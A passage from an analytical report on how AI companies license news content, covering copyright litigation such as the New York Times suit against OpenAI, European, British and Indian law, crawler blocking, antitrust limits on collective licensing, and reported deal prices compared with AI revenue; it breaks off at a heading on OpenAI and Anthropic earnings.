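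Interest groups read the Ross decision differently. The Copyright Alliance, a lobby for rights holders, published *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026). Authors Alliance, a nonprofit that promotes wide access to knowledge, objects in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court got the merger doctrine wrong. Under that doctrine, copyright does not protect a sentence if there are only a few ways to express its idea. A narrow view of merger suits news publishers, whose articles contain many plain statements of fact.

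### The New York Times and OpenAI

The case that matters most to news publishers is still open. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and in April 2025 a panel of judges combined a dozen similar suits before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. In September 2026 the two sides asked Stein to decide on fair use without a trial. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* that Stein accepted 56 briefs from outside groups on 6 November. Stein had not ruled by the middle of that month.

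OpenAI says its models learn from articles instead of reproducing them. According to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), OpenAI's expert searched 20 million chats and found 24 outputs that copied an article word for word, about one in 830,000. This is good evidence that ordinary users rarely get whole passages from ChatGPT. But most chats aren't about the news, so the rate would be higher among those that are. A reader who gets an accurate paraphrase may also have no reason to visit the newspaper.

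The U.S. government has filed a brief that favours fair use. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reports that several of the outside briefs attack the market dilution theory, and that the publishers are suing over 10.8 million works. Statutory damages on that many works would be $8.1 billion at the minimum of $750 per work, and $32.4 billion at the Anthropic settlement's rate of $3,000 per work. The total could be far smaller, because the law counts all the parts of a compilation as one work, and a judge might treat a whole day's newspaper as a compilation.

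The most important precedent for a collective in Stein's court is *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), in which the appeals court for New York ruled against an oil company whose scientists photocopied journal articles for their files. Texaco could have bought a licence from the Copyright Clearance Center, so the judges counted the lost fees as harm. They tried to avoid circular reasoning by counting only markets that were traditional, reasonable or likely to develop. Copyright Alliance (2026) relies on the case in its brief to Stein and lists recent AI deals as proof that a market for training data already exists.

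If Stein follows this argument, Yahoo's licence has value beyond its fee, because each new licence makes it easier to prove that a market exists. But cheap early licences are also a risk for publishers, because a court that bases damages on lost fees will look at what other companies pay, and low fees would keep the award low.

Whatever Stein decides, the losing side will probably appeal. In the Ross case, which Thomson Reuters filed in 2020, the appeal took 19 months from the trial judge's decision. On a similar schedule, the appeals court in New York might rule in mid-2028, and the Supreme Court could take another year. Mather's projection ends in late 2029, so publishers may have to negotiate for most of the period it covers without knowing whether training requires a licence.

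### Retrieval

Publishers have a stronger case on retrieval, because an answer often immediately gives the user the substance of particular articles. In Stein's court, the news publishers argue that neither training nor retrieval is fair use, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). They also deny that leaving their pages open to crawlers gave AI companies an implied licence. A site that states its terms through RSL should find it easier to show that it gave no such licence.

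*Fox News Network v. TVEyes* (2018), from the same appeals court as *Texaco*, is a close precedent. TVEyes recorded television broadcasts and let paying clients search them by keyword and watch clips of up to ten minutes. The judges agreed that the service was somewhat transformative, since it helped clients find the broadcasts they needed. They still ruled against TVEyes because the service gave clients nearly everything they wanted from Fox's programmes and took licensing revenue that belonged to Fox.

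The U.S. Copyright Office took a similar view in its May 2025 report on AI training, which does not bind judges. The Office concluded that some training would be fair use and some would not, and that retrieval was less likely to be transformative when a system summarised news articles instead of linking to them. Unlike Alsup, it accepted as possible harms both market dilution and the loss of fees where a licensing market exists or is likely to develop. It advised the government to let voluntary licensing grow and to consider a form of extended collective licence only if the market failed.

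Copyright protects the wording of an article but not the facts in it. A service that reads five reports of a flood and writes its own two-sentence answer may not copy any protected wording in that answer, although it makes temporary copies of the reports. In November 2025, a New York judge allowed publishers to proceed with a claim that the AI company Cohere had produced summaries close enough to their articles to replace them. Retrieval fees may therefore depend on how an answer is written, and an AI company could try to avoid them by shortening its answers.

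Even a publisher that wins an infringement suit may not be able to shut a service down. The Supreme Court held in *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006) that a patent owner who proves infringement has no automatic right to a court order stopping it, and judges apply the same test in copyright cases. A judge could let an answer service continue and pay a rate the court considered reasonable. Publishers would then be paid, but they could no longer threaten to withdraw their content, and the higher fees in the bargaining examples depend on that threat.

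Congress could change this, but the White House has not asked it to require payment. According to Jurcys and Fenwick, the administration's legislative recommendations of 20 March 2026 considered training fair use, left the question to the courts and suggested that Congress explore voluntary licensing. A 2025 Senate bill would instead make AI companies liable unless they had obtained explicit consent.

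### Europe, Britain and India

Under Article 4 of a 2019 European Union copyright directive, a developer may carry out text and data mining, the computer analysis of large collections, by copying works it can lawfully access, unless the owner has opted out. For material on the web, the opt-out must be machine-readable. A publisher can therefore demand a licence fee for this copying only if it has opted out.

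It is hard to tell whether a developer respected the opt-out. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, but the summary may not show whether a particular newspaper is in it. Jurcys and Fenwick report that members of the European Parliament have pushed for a law presuming that a company used protected work unless it discloses enough to prove otherwise. This would help small publishers most, since they can least afford to prove that a developer used their work. Parliament cannot propose such a law itself, so the European Commission would have to do so.

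In November 2025, GEMA, a German collective that represents songwriters, won a case against OpenAI in a Munich court. The court found that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics of nine songs, and held that the text-mining exception does not cover memorised copies. The ruling came from a court of first instance and concerned famous lyrics, which appear many times in training data. Showing that a model had memorised an ordinary news report would be much harder.

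Britain has no general copyright exception for commercial text mining. The government proposed an opt-out system like the EU's in December 2024 but backed away from it in March 2026 after protests from artists and publishers. British publishers therefore have a stronger formal right to refuse than those in the EU. But in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, Getty dropped its claim about training because it could not show that the training took place in Britain, and in November 2025 the High Court held that the model was not an infringing copy. A developer that trains abroad may thus be able to sell its model in Britain without a licence.

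India has considered the system that most resembles Mather's calculation. In December 2025, a committee set up by the country's industry department proposed a mandatory blanket licence for training. Developers could train on any work they had lawfully accessed, and owners could not refuse. Once developers began selling their AI systems, they would pay a percentage of the revenue. A government-appointed body would set the rate, and a single nonprofit would collect the money and pass it to the organisations that represent each kind of work.

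Such a licence would remove most of the uncertainty about whether a company has to pay, and it would cover companies that don't want to negotiate. However, owners could not withhold their work, so the rate would depend on what officials thought reasonable. They might set it well below 15%, especially if they wanted to attract AI companies. Publishers would also share the royalty with all other kinds of creators. The proposal covers only training, so fees for retrieval would have to be settled in other ways.

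### The case against mandatory payment

*The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a policy brief for the Lisbon Council, a Brussels think tank, argues in detail against compulsory licensing. Biga is an economist at Krakow University of Economics, and Meta, the defendant in *Kadrey*, funded the research project behind the brief.

Biga argues that if developers needed permission for every piece of content, so many owners could block a project that nobody would be able to make good use of the data. Economists call this the tragedy of the anticommons. He also says that AI needs a lot of capital, so charging fees before products are profitable could leave creators with a smaller industry to collect from, or none. Developers can move their training to countries with looser rules, such as Japan and Singapore. A company that has planned its work around the EU's present rules would suffer if legislators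 changed them halfway through.

In the central scenario of Biga's brief, the EU's opt-out system preserves €942 billion of additional GDP by 2035, compared with a system in which developers must get permission first. With no restrictions, the gain would be €1.2 trillion. Biga describes the €258 billion difference as the price of letting owners opt out.

Both figures are measured against the permission-first system, so they depend on how badly that system would slow AI down. The anticommons argument is convincing if developers must find and negotiate with millions of owners. It is much weaker against a collective or statutory licence, which is meant to replace those negotiations with one payment. A fee based on revenue also costs a young company little, though it could still hurt one that has large sales and no profit.

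The argument about relocation is harder to answer, because a country that charges for training may only drive the work abroad. The British case shows that a company can train in one country and sell in another. India's plan deals with this by basing the charge on revenue instead of copying, but it would need to collect from foreign companies. Retrieval is harder to move abroad, because an answer service has to keep fetching new pages from publishers' sites.

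Biga adds that creators would keep their rights over what a model produces, even if training were free. This protects a novelist whose plot and sentences turn up in a chatbot's output better than it protects a newspaper, because a service can report everything an investigation uncovered without repeating a sentence of it. But rival newspapers have always been allowed to rewrite one another's stories, and a fee for using facts would give publishers a right they have never had.

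Supporters of free training also compare it to reading. President Trump said in 2025 that an AI programme could not succeed if it had to pay for every article or book it learned from, and others warn that licensing would help China overtake the United States. Chhabria was not persuaded that payment would stop the technology. He wrote that AI companies expected to earn billions or even trillions of dollars, and would find a way to pay for copyrighted works if they needed them as badly as they said.

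The two sides come closest on technical standards. Biga wants opt-outs to be standardised, unambiguous and machine-readable, and RSL was designed to provide this. An AI company could therefore accept RSL as a way for rights holders to opt out, while opposing any duty to pay those who have not done so.

### Blocking crawlers

RSL cannot force crawlers to comply, so content delivery networks would have to block those that don't, as Crowell's *How Really Simple Licensing May Change Online Content Licensing* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, points out. These networks, run by companies such as Cloudflare, Akamai and Fastly, keep copies of websites on servers around the world and answer visitors' requests on the sites' behalf, so they can refuse a crawler before it reaches the publisher's own servers.

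A network recognises crawlers that identify themselves by their stated names and internet addresses. To catch disguised ones, it looks for behaviour unusual for a human reader, such as opening hundreds of pages a minute. In August 2025, Cloudflare accused the answer service Perplexity of disguising its crawlers to get around blocks, which Perplexity disputed. Cloudflare has blocked AI crawlers by default on new sites since July 2025. Because the three networks serve a large part of the web, a publisher no longer needs its own engineers to keep most known crawlers away.

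Blocking works best for new material. An article published this morning is not yet in any dataset, and an answer service that cannot fetch it must wait until somebody else repeats the news. Blocking comes too late for older material, because AI companies already have their own copies of much of the web, and a nonprofit called Common Crawl has for years published archives of web pages that anyone can download.

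New articles are also available outside the publisher's own site. Agencies and partner sites republish them, other outlets summarise them, and some companies collect web pages to sell. In October 2025, Reddit sued Perplexity and three data companies, accusing them of taking its users' posts from Google's search results. Reddit said it had created a test post that only Google's crawler could see, and that Perplexity's service could repeat its contents within hours. Browser agents, which are programs that operate a web browser for a user, can also reach paywalled articles. If an agent logs in with a subscriber's password and opens one article at a time, it looks much like the subscriber.

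These leaks reduce the price. If the company in the earlier example could recover two thirds of the lost value from other sources, its revenue without a deal would be $90 million instead of $70 million. An equal split would then give publishers $5 million.

A technical barrier can also give publishers a legal claim. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a U.S. law of 1998, forbids circumventing measures that control access to copyrighted work. Mills reports that Canadian news publishers made such claims in a suit against Anthropic in October 2026. These claims do not depend on fair use in the same way, because the offence is getting past the barrier. But the barrier must actually control access. Stein dismissed a claim by the publisher Ziff Davis that OpenAI had circumvented protection by ignoring robots.txt, a file that states which pages crawlers should avoid but does not block them. A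 publisher that only adds RSL terms to that file probably could not use this law.

Publishers would lose more by blocking Google than by blocking any other AI company. Its search crawler collects pages for both ordinary results and the AI summaries above them. Publishers can use a separate control, Google-Extended, to keep their pages from being used to train and ground Gemini models, but it does not remove a site from the search summaries. Google knows that a publisher earning $5 million a year from search visitors would not risk that income to get a $1 million AI licence.

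Penske Media, which publishes *Rolling Stone*, challenged the arrangement under antitrust law, but Judge Amit Mehta dismissed its suit in 2026. The European Commission opened an investigation in December 2025 into how Google uses publishers' content for AI. Unless regulators make Google separate the two uses, a collective could have leverage over OpenAI or Perplexity but almost none over Google.

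### Selling together

Publishers compete with one another, and U.S. antitrust law treats price agreements between competitors as one of the most serious offences. Crowell lists antitrust among the legal risks of collective licensing. A collective that negotiates one fee for thousands of websites needs to explain how it differs from a cartel.

In *Broadcast Music, Inc. v. CBS* (1979), the television network CBS argued that the blanket licences sold by the music collectives ASCAP and BMI were illegal price-fixing. The Supreme Court refused to rule them illegal automatically and told the lower courts to weigh their benefits against their harm to competition. It reasoned that no single songwriter could sell immediate access to millions of songs, and that a network would otherwise need thousands of separate negotiations. CBS could still buy rights directly from songwriters, because they had given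 the collectives only non-exclusive rights. The licences survived the lower courts' review.

The ILC's voluntary, non-exclusive licences follow this model, so an AI company that dislikes the collective's price can negotiate with the members directly. Many members are small sites with which no AI company would negotiate separately, which strengthens the argument for collective licensing. That argument is weaker for the largest publishers, which have shown they can sell their work alone.

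Members' freedom to license their content separately makes the collective licence easier to defend, but it also lets AI companies sign them up one by one for less. Members could prevent this by agreeing to sell only through the collective, or to block any crawler whose owner refused its terms. Either agreement would look much more like a boycott. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court ruled against lawyers in Washington who had jointly refused to take court-appointed cases until the city raised their fees, even though the fees were low and the lawyers had public sympathy. A publisher may block a crawler on its own, but an agreement among thousands to do so until the price rises would be legally dangerous without an exemption.

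Congress has considered an antitrust exemption for news publishers. The Journalism Competition and Preservation Act would have let them jointly negotiate with large platforms and jointly withhold their content, but it never passed. Other countries have been more willing to help publishers bargain. Australia's 2021 code, for example, lets news businesses negotiate collectively with platforms that the government designates, and sends the two sides to arbitration if they cannot agree.

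A collective strong enough to command a high price would probably attract regulators. Settlements with the Justice Department dating from 1941 limit ASCAP's and BMI's power over radio stations. If every large AI company needed the ILC's licence, the ILC might have to accept similar conditions, and a judge could decide whether 15% of revenue was reasonable.

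## What AI companies pay for content now

Some AI companies already pay publishers, though the courts have not settled whether they must. These payments are the closest thing to a market test of Mather's 15% to 35% range. Most of the contracts are secret. Everything-PR's *Publisher AI Licensing Deals* (2026), a trade site's running list of more than 40 deals, includes a dollar figure for only about one in five.

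### The best-documented deals

In May 2024, OpenAI agreed to pay News Corp more than $250 million over five years, according to the *Wall Street Journal*, which News Corp owns. News Corp has never stated a value. Rob Kelly, who tracks such deals, notes in Media & the Machine's *The 7 Deal Points of AI Content Licensing Agreements* that the total includes credits for OpenAI's technology, so the cash payment is smaller. OpenAI can train on the newspapers' articles and display them in ChatGPT. The deal excludes the book publisher HarperCollins and Factiva, a database of articles from about 30,000 sources.

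Reddit's figure is firmer because it comes from a company filing. Before going public in 2024, Reddit disclosed data-licensing contracts worth at least $203 million over two to three years, 404 Media reported, or about $68 million to $102 million a year. Google reportedly accounts for about $60 million of that, under a licence that Kelly says lasts two and a half years. Reddit's users own the copyright in their posts, so Google was probably paying mainly for a dependable feed.

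Meta started buying news later. In December 2025 it signed seven multi-year deals with publishers including CNN, Fox News and USA Today, and in March 2026 it reportedly agreed to pay News Corp up to $50 million a year for three years. Davies (2026) reports in *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* that the latest to sign is Condé Nast, which publishes *Vogue* and the *New Yorker*. Two people told her that Condé Nast's departing chief executive disclosed the multi-year deal at an internal meeting, but its price is not public. David Buttle, a consultant to publishers, thinks Condé Nast's articles on products and lifestyle could support shopping features in Meta's AI.

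People Inc., the magazine group formerly called Dotdash Meredith, also has a deal with Meta. Its chief innovation officer, Jon Roberts, has described the deal as flat-rate and "all-you-can-eat". In the third quarter of 2026 the group reported $52.7 million of "licensing and other" revenue and named Meta and Apple News as significant contributors. Apple News pays for articles that people read in an app, so only part of the $52.7 million comes from AI.

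The table adds prices from Quartz and Everything-PR.

| Seller and buyer | Reported price | Length | Use | Basis of the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News Corp, OpenAI | Over $250 million in total, partly credits | 5 years | Training and display | Press report |
| Reddit, Google | About $60 million a year | 2.5 years | Training and search | Press report; a filing gives the total for all contracts |
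| News Corp, Meta | Up to $50 million a year | 3 years | Training and chatbot answers | Press report |
| *New York Times*, Amazon | $20 million to $25 million a year | Not disclosed | Training, voice assistant and shopping assistant | Press report |
| People Inc., OpenAI | At least $16 million a year | Multi-year | Training and answers | Press report, consistent with an earnings call |
| Axel Springer, OpenAI | About $13 million a year | 3 years | Training and answers | Press report |
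| Wiley, unnamed technology company | $23 million | One-off | Training on published books | Earnings call |
| Condé Nast, Meta | Not disclosed | Multi-year | Not disclosed | No price reported |

Anthropic, one of the two companies whose revenue Mather used, is missing from the table. In November 2026, Adweek reported that Anthropic had licensed election results from the Associated Press, which would be its first deal with a news publisher. Neither Anthropic nor the AP has confirmed the deal, and no price is known.

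### The $2.9 billion estimate

The trade press also cites a much larger number. Kohl, in *On Neutral Ground*, writes that AI companies committed an estimated $2.9 billion in licensing fees in 2025, but gives no source. The number probably comes from Media & the Machine's *5 Takeaways from the AI Content Licensing Deals I'm Tracking*, where Kelly put total commitments at $2.92 billion as of 28 January 2025. If so, Kohl has mistaken the date of the estimate for the period it covers. Kelly counted everything AI companies had promised since 2023, including payments not due until years later.

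Kelly had a price for 16 of the 34 deals he was tracking. Those 16 averaged $24 million a year, and he applied that average to all 34 to get $817 million a year. He then multiplied by an average length of 3.5 years, based on six deals, which gives $2.86 billion, slightly less than his total. The six lengths he later published average 3.58 years, which gives $2.93 billion, so he probably used the unrounded average in his calculation.

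The weak point is the price assumed for the other 18 deals. Reporters are more likely to learn the price of a very large deal, and OpenAI was reportedly offering news organisations only $1 million to $5 million a year in 2024. If the 18 deals averaged $3 million, the yearly total would fall from $817 million to about $440 million. Kelly says his average is probably a bit high, but he also expects that he has missed deals. His list includes six Shutterstock deals, and Shutterstock mainly sells photographs, so even a correct total would overstate what publishers of text receive.

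Market-research firms give larger totals that are even less useful here. Quartz cites one firm that valued the whole market for AI training datasets at $3.59 billion in 2025, and another that valued dataset licensing alone at $4.8 billion. The firms must be counting different things, since licensing is only part of the dataset market, and neither figure is specific to publishers.

### Payments as a share of AI revenue

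Press reports put OpenAI's revenue at about $3.7 billion in 2024 and $13 billion in 2025. Estimates of licensing payments vary widely as a share of those figures.

| Payments counted | Yearly payments | OpenAI revenue | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 34 deals on Kelly's first list, by all buyers | $817 million | $3.7 billion (2024) | 22% |
| The 18 OpenAI deals on that list, at Kelly's average price | $432 million | $3.7 billion (2024) | 12% |
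| The 24 OpenAI deals Kelly had logged by June 2026, at the same average | $576 million | $13 billion (2025) | 4.4% |
| The six OpenAI deals with a reported yearly price | $92 million to $97 million | $13 billion (2025) | 0.7% |

The 22% figure is within Mather's range only because it is based on payments by Google, Microsoft, Meta and others but on the revenue of OpenAI alone. The 12% figure is based on payments and matching revenue, but it relies on Kelly's high average and includes a full year of payments for deals signed partway through 2024.

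For 2025, 4.4% is probably too high for the same reason, and 0.7% is too low because it leaves out every deal without a published price, including Reddit's with OpenAI. Twenty of the 24 deals on the June list have no published price. If those averaged $3 million a year, OpenAI would be paying around $155 million a year in total, or 1.2% of its 2025 revenue. Two of the six priced deals, with newspaper groups in India, date from September 2026, so the payments and revenue don't cover exactly the same year. OpenAI has grown since 2025, so the present share is likely to be lower unless its payments have grown as fast. Including Anthropic, which has a great deal of revenue and no published licence fee, would lower the share further. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors was compensation for piracy, so it doesn't belong in the calculation.

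OpenAI would have had to pay publishers $1.95 billion to reach 15% of its 2025 revenue. That is more than three times the high estimate and about 20 times the payments whose prices were reported.

Private deals could fill some of the gap. In Media & the Machine's *AI Content Licensing Deals* (2026), a former Meta dealmaker guesses that there are 50 to 100 private deals for every public one. At that ratio, OpenAI would have 1,200 to 2,400 private deals, which would have to average between about $570,000 and $1.1 million a year to bring the high estimate up to 15%. But in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Licensing Markets and Platform Power* (2026), Courtney Radsch of the Open Markets Institute, an American anti-monopoly group, says that OpenAI has only a couple of people negotiating with publishers. Private deals also cover very different kinds of data. One data supplier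 told Kelly that an AI company had bought a database of dog barks.

The flat fee explains much of the fall between 2024 and 2025. News Corp's $50 million a year was 1.4% of OpenAI's revenue in 2024 and 0.4% in 2025, under the same contract. A contract for 1.4% of revenue would have paid about $176 million in 2025. Publishers therefore have good reason to want a revenue share, and a fast-growing company has equally good reason to prefer a flat fee.

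### From flat fees to payment for use

Many early contracts combined a fixed sum with a variable one. The *Financial Times* reported that Axel Springer, the German owner of *Bild* and *Politico*, received a one-off payment for training and would also get a larger annual fee. *Time*'s chief operating officer said that some of its licensing revenue was fixed and "a lot of it is variable". Such contracts guarantee a publisher some income and let it earn more if its articles are popular in AI answers.

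The vast majority of the 2024 deals in Kelly's count of 99 included training. In September 2026 he told The Media Copilot that training is now the main emphasis in 40% to 50% of deals. Meanwhile, deals for live access or credited answers rose from 2 in 2023 to 11 in 2024 and 18 in 2025, according to his June list, and he projected 34 for 2026.

Google, which has avoided large lump sums, is testing an "AI contribution pilot", described in *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026). Google pays when it judges that a publisher's content contributed "significantly" to an answer in Gemini or in its AI search features. The publisher sees a monthly sum in Search Console, Google's dashboard for website owners, with no explanation of how Google calculated it. Google has approached at least dozens of publishers, and small and mid-sized ones have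 shown more interest than large ones. Critics quoted in the article think the scheme is meant more to help Google legally than to pay publishers.

The pilot is separate from Google's News AI programme, which pays for additional rights to news content and covered more than 400 publications by October 2026. Google has not disclosed what it pays them.

Microsoft opened its Publisher Content Marketplace with eight invited publishers, Digital Content Next reports. When an AI system requests an article through the marketplace, the publisher earns money for that use. In Digiday's *People Inc.'s Jon Roberts on the AI licensing boom*, Roberts says Microsoft rejected a single flat price because it would reward clickbait. Amazon was reportedly developing its own marketplace, and Kohl says it has entered the business. Amazon already pays the British newspaper group Reach based on how much its Nova models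 and Alexa voice assistant use Reach's content.

Cloudflare, which had let websites charge for each crawl, switched in July 2026 to charging AI companies when content contributes to an answer. Pachal cites a study by the marketing software company AirOps, which found that only about 15% of the pages ChatGPT retrieves make it into its final answers. If the price per page stayed the same, a publisher moving from payment per retrieval to payment per use would lose about 85% of its income from these payments. To keep that income the same, the price per page would have to be more than six times as high.

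As a rough guide, Roberts suggests publishers might earn about $15 for every 1,000 times an AI system reads their pages. He bases this on what OpenAI charges customers for 1,000 web searches, which is $10, or $25 for a premium version. At $15 per 1,000 reads, a publisher would need 3.3 billion reads a year to match News Corp's $50 million, and OpenAI would have to pay for 130 billion reads to spend 15% of its 2025 revenue. The rate is optimistic, because it takes the price of a whole search service and gives publishers a similar amount for one part of that service.

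Some deals compensate content owners partly by sending them customers. Yelp's agreement with OpenAI puts a button in ChatGPT's answers that lets a user ask a plumber for a quote, which gives Yelp a sales lead. Kelly expects the *New York Times* to settle its lawsuit on similar terms and sell subscriptions, games and recipes inside the answers. The totals above exclude this kind of income, which could be worth more than a fee to a publisher with something else to sell. Such a deal would be of little use to a local newspaper that only sells advertising on its own site.

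### Whether the large deals are slowing

Pachal bases his view that large deals are slowing mainly on what people in the industry say. A publishing executive told a meeting in London in autumn 2026 that talks with AI companies had nearly stopped. Katya Gorchinskaya, a consultant who maintains a database of AI projects in newsrooms, considers the market for deals with model makers effectively closed.

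Kelly had reached the opposite conclusion in June, when he called licensing "accelerating". He counted 12 deals in 2023 and 28 in 2024, and projected 36 for 2026 after a dip in 2025. These figures are hard to reconcile with his total of 91, which leaves 51 deals for 2025 and the first half of 2026, too many for a dip followed by a year of 36. *Outsell AI Licensing Deal Tracker* (Logue, 2026) also recorded more than 90 public deals by June, which supports Kelly's total but not his yearly figures.

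AI companies are still signing content deals. In the second half of November 2026, OpenAI signed deals with the media division of the French luxury group LVMH and with the publisher of *Le Figaro*, and Condé Nast's agreement with Meta became public. *Pay Us for Our Content* (White, 2026) lists a Belgian report that Google had secretly agreed to pay the newspaper group Mediahuis €40 million.

There is better evidence that the typical price has fallen. News Corp's contract with Meta is the only new one in 2026 known to approach $50 million a year. OpenAI reportedly pays the publisher of the *Times of India* about $5 million a year and the Indian Express Group about $3 million. Village Media, a Canadian local news company, got technical support, credits for OpenAI's software and an undisclosed amount of funding. AI companies first bought from the owners of famous titles and huge archives, so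 later deals would probably be smaller even if the companies valued content as much as before.

Demand for the content is growing. Tens of thousands of bots try to copy People Inc.'s pages every day, and the company blocks all but 38. At the *Financial Times*, one trial account tried to open about a million articles in eight hours from 700,000 internet addresses. This is evidence that somebody wants both publishers' work, but it is of little use for estimating how much they would pay if copying were impossible.

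### Why buyers set the price

Pachal (2026), in *Publishers finally have AI buyers but no say in the price*, cites the media writer Brian Morrissey's example of overlapping content: an AI service needs only one enchilada recipe, however good a particular site's is. A service can also buy from data brokers such as Exa and Tavily, which copy web pages on a large scale and sell access to them. One estimate puts this business at about $1 billion a year, more than Kelly's estimate of everything AI companies paid through licences in 2024. Very little of the money reaches publishers. So buyers will spend substantial sums on web content, but many are paying to have it collected and cleaned, not for the writing itself.

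Exa charges $1 for the full text of 1,000 pages. Bright Data, another broker, lists 100,000 news articles for $250 ($2.50 per thousand). Roberts's suggested price of $15 per thousand is six times Bright Data's and 15 times Exa's. A publisher could justify some of the difference by offering clean text, immediate access and freedom from lawsuits. Roberts makes this argument too, and says nobody will buy if publishers are "just trying to add a tax to a system".

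In most of the new schemes, the buyer also measures the content's contribution. Google decides which articles contributed significantly, and Microsoft is developing prices based on content's "demonstrated value". Kohl argues that buyers should not keep the accounts, and wants an independent, industry-owned body to settle payments. He compares this body to the network American banks use to clear transfers, whose operators have no stake in the payments. A collective such as the ILC could fill this role for its own members, but only if licensees gave it records it could audit.

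### *Same Gatekeepers, New Tollbooths*

The most detailed account of who gets paid is *Same Gatekeepers, New Tollbooths*, which Radsch and her colleague Karina Montoya published in spring 2026. It took about two years and drew on more than 35 interviews and consultations with publishers, creators and licensing start-ups, according to Open Markets Institute's *Landmark New Report Warns That A Flawed AI Content Market is Accelerating*. This method is better suited to studying how the market works than to measuring prices, because the start-ups have a service to promote and the publishers' contracts are confidential.

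Radsch and Montoya divide the market into three tiers. In the first, large publishers with well-known brands, which are also the most able to sue, have bilateral deals. In the second, more than a dozen intermediaries offer to block crawlers, track use and collect payments for publishers. The third tier, by far the largest, consists of publishers that receive nothing, including most local newspapers, regional broadcasters, Indigenous and ethnic media, and publications in languages other than English.

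Intermediaries take very different cuts. TollBit, which charges AI crawlers for access, takes nothing from publishers, while ProRata keeps 50%. Radsch compares a 30% cut with the commissions of Apple's and Google's app stores, which she considers monopoly prices. ProRata's share is not quite comparable, because the company runs the answer service that earns the money and pays for the computing. As far as Kelly knew in September 2026, ProRata had not yet paid its publishers anything. The ILC's planned ceiling of 10% would be low for this market, though higher than TollBit's cut.

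A deal doesn't protect a publisher's traffic either. Radsch and Montoya use TollBit data on how often people click a publisher's link when an AI service shows it to them. During 2025 the rate fell from 8.8% to 1.3% for publishers with deals, and from 0.8% to 0.27% for those without. Writing for Brookings, Radsch says the advantage of having a deal had "essentially evaporated". The gap did shrink from 8 percentage points to about 1, but publishers with deals still got almost five times as many clicks per link. Those publishers tend to be better known, so they might have got more clicks even without a deal.

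AI services supplied only 0.04% of the visits that publishers received from other sites. OpenAI crawled about 1,700 pages for each visitor it sent back to publishers, and Anthropic crawled about 73,000.

Radsch says the largest technology companies' entry into the second tier puts publishers in a "double bind". Google's AI answers reduce visits to publishers' sites, which makes publishers more dependent on licensing, and Google and Microsoft run the programmes that pay for licences. She expects start-ups to struggle against companies that both run the marketplace and are its main customers. Radsch and Montoya want legislators to require payment through statutory licences, allow collective bargaining and make companies disclose the terms of their deals.

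### Whether licensing can replace lost income

Scott Purcell, co-founder of the Australian men's lifestyle site Man of Many, thinks News Corp's deal has misled the industry. In AdNews' *AI licensing isn't a life raft for the publishing industry* (2026), he estimates that a mid-sized independent publisher could get at most a few hundred thousand dollars a year, and says AI companies aren't calling. His site spent millions producing more than 10,000 articles in 13 years, which would sell for about $25 in total at Bright Data's price of a quarter of a cent each.

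Woahn, who co-founded a company that helps publishers license content to AI services, argues that developers will pay for training data only occasionally. A developer can reuse a dataset for several generations of models, and Chinese developers release competitive models trained on unlicensed text, which makes rivals reluctant to pay. He compares training to an engineer's education, where the university earns nothing each time a graduate applies what it taught. He is more hopeful about retrieval, where each question creates new demand, but that is also his company's business. Part of his argument is out of date, because he cited the two 2025 rulings on books as a trend towards fair use before the appeals court ruled against Ross.

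The totals support the sceptics. Radsch cites industry estimates that publishers lose $2 billion a year in advertising because AI services and search engines send them fewer readers. Kelly's $817 million would cover about 40% of that, and the lower figure of $440 million about 22%. The money also goes to different publishers from the ones losing it, since a local newspaper gains nothing from a payment to News Corp. For the few publishers that are paid, though, the income is unusually valuable. Kelly once ran a content-licensing business with annual sales of $2 million and costs of $200,000. He calculates that OpenAI's $250 million is two and a half times News Corp's net income over the previous five years.

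Publishers can reply that low prices reflect their weak bargaining position more than the value of their work. Thousands of them face a handful of buyers, a disadvantage Buttle described to the Reuters Institute. Pachal adds that few companies want to set up a system to pay for training data when a court might soon declare it free. Purcell's quarter of a cent also depends on the law. Bright Data defeated suits by Meta and X for scraping their sites, but neither company was defending copyright in articles it had written, so a news publisher could still win.

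Radsch also thinks current prices cover too little. She considers it a mistake to charge only for retrieval and nothing for training, because a service that retrieves an article still needs a trained model to turn it into an answer. Her argument would justify higher fees if courts decide that developers need a licence to train. If courts decide that they don't, publishers could charge for training only by making payment for it a condition of something else AI companies want, such as fast access to new articles.

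A better legal position would close only part of the gap. In the earlier bargaining example, an even chance of free use halved the fee, so a certain victory in court would double it. Doubling the highest estimate for OpenAI, 4.4%, gives less than 9% of revenue, and doubling 1.2% gives 2.4%. To reach 15%, a collective would also have to stop AI companies from going to brokers, or from one member to another, for the same information.

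## The comparison with display advertising

Even if publishers received 15% to 35% of AI companies' revenue, the total could still be less than U.S. display advertising spending in late 2029, depending on how much advertisers spend by then and how fast AI companies grow.

### What counts as display

The Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), an online advertising trade body, has published figures for the American market since 1996. The accounting firm PwC runs the survey behind them. IAB and PwC's *Internet Advertising Revenue Report* (2026) puts display revenue at $81.6 billion in 2025, up 9.8% from 2024. Display covers banners, interactive "rich media" ads, sponsorships and native ads, which blend in with the page around them.

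Ads that run in a video player are a separate category, worth $78.0 billion, though a banner containing moving images still counts as display. If Mather counted video ads as display, licensing would have to overtake a market nearly twice as large.

The display figure includes some of the $117.7 billion in social media advertising revenue. The survey's five formats (search, display, video, audio and other) already add up to the U.S. total of $294.6 billion, so the social figure must overlap with them. An image in a social feed would count as display and a clip as video. If all social ads fall into those two formats, at least $39.7 billion of display revenue comes from social networks, because video totals only $78.0 billion. The true amount is probably much higher, since video also includes advertising on streaming television.

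Display revenue has grown every year since 2021, by between 4.0% and 12.4%. If it keeps growing at 9.8% a year, it will reach about $119 billion in 2029.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

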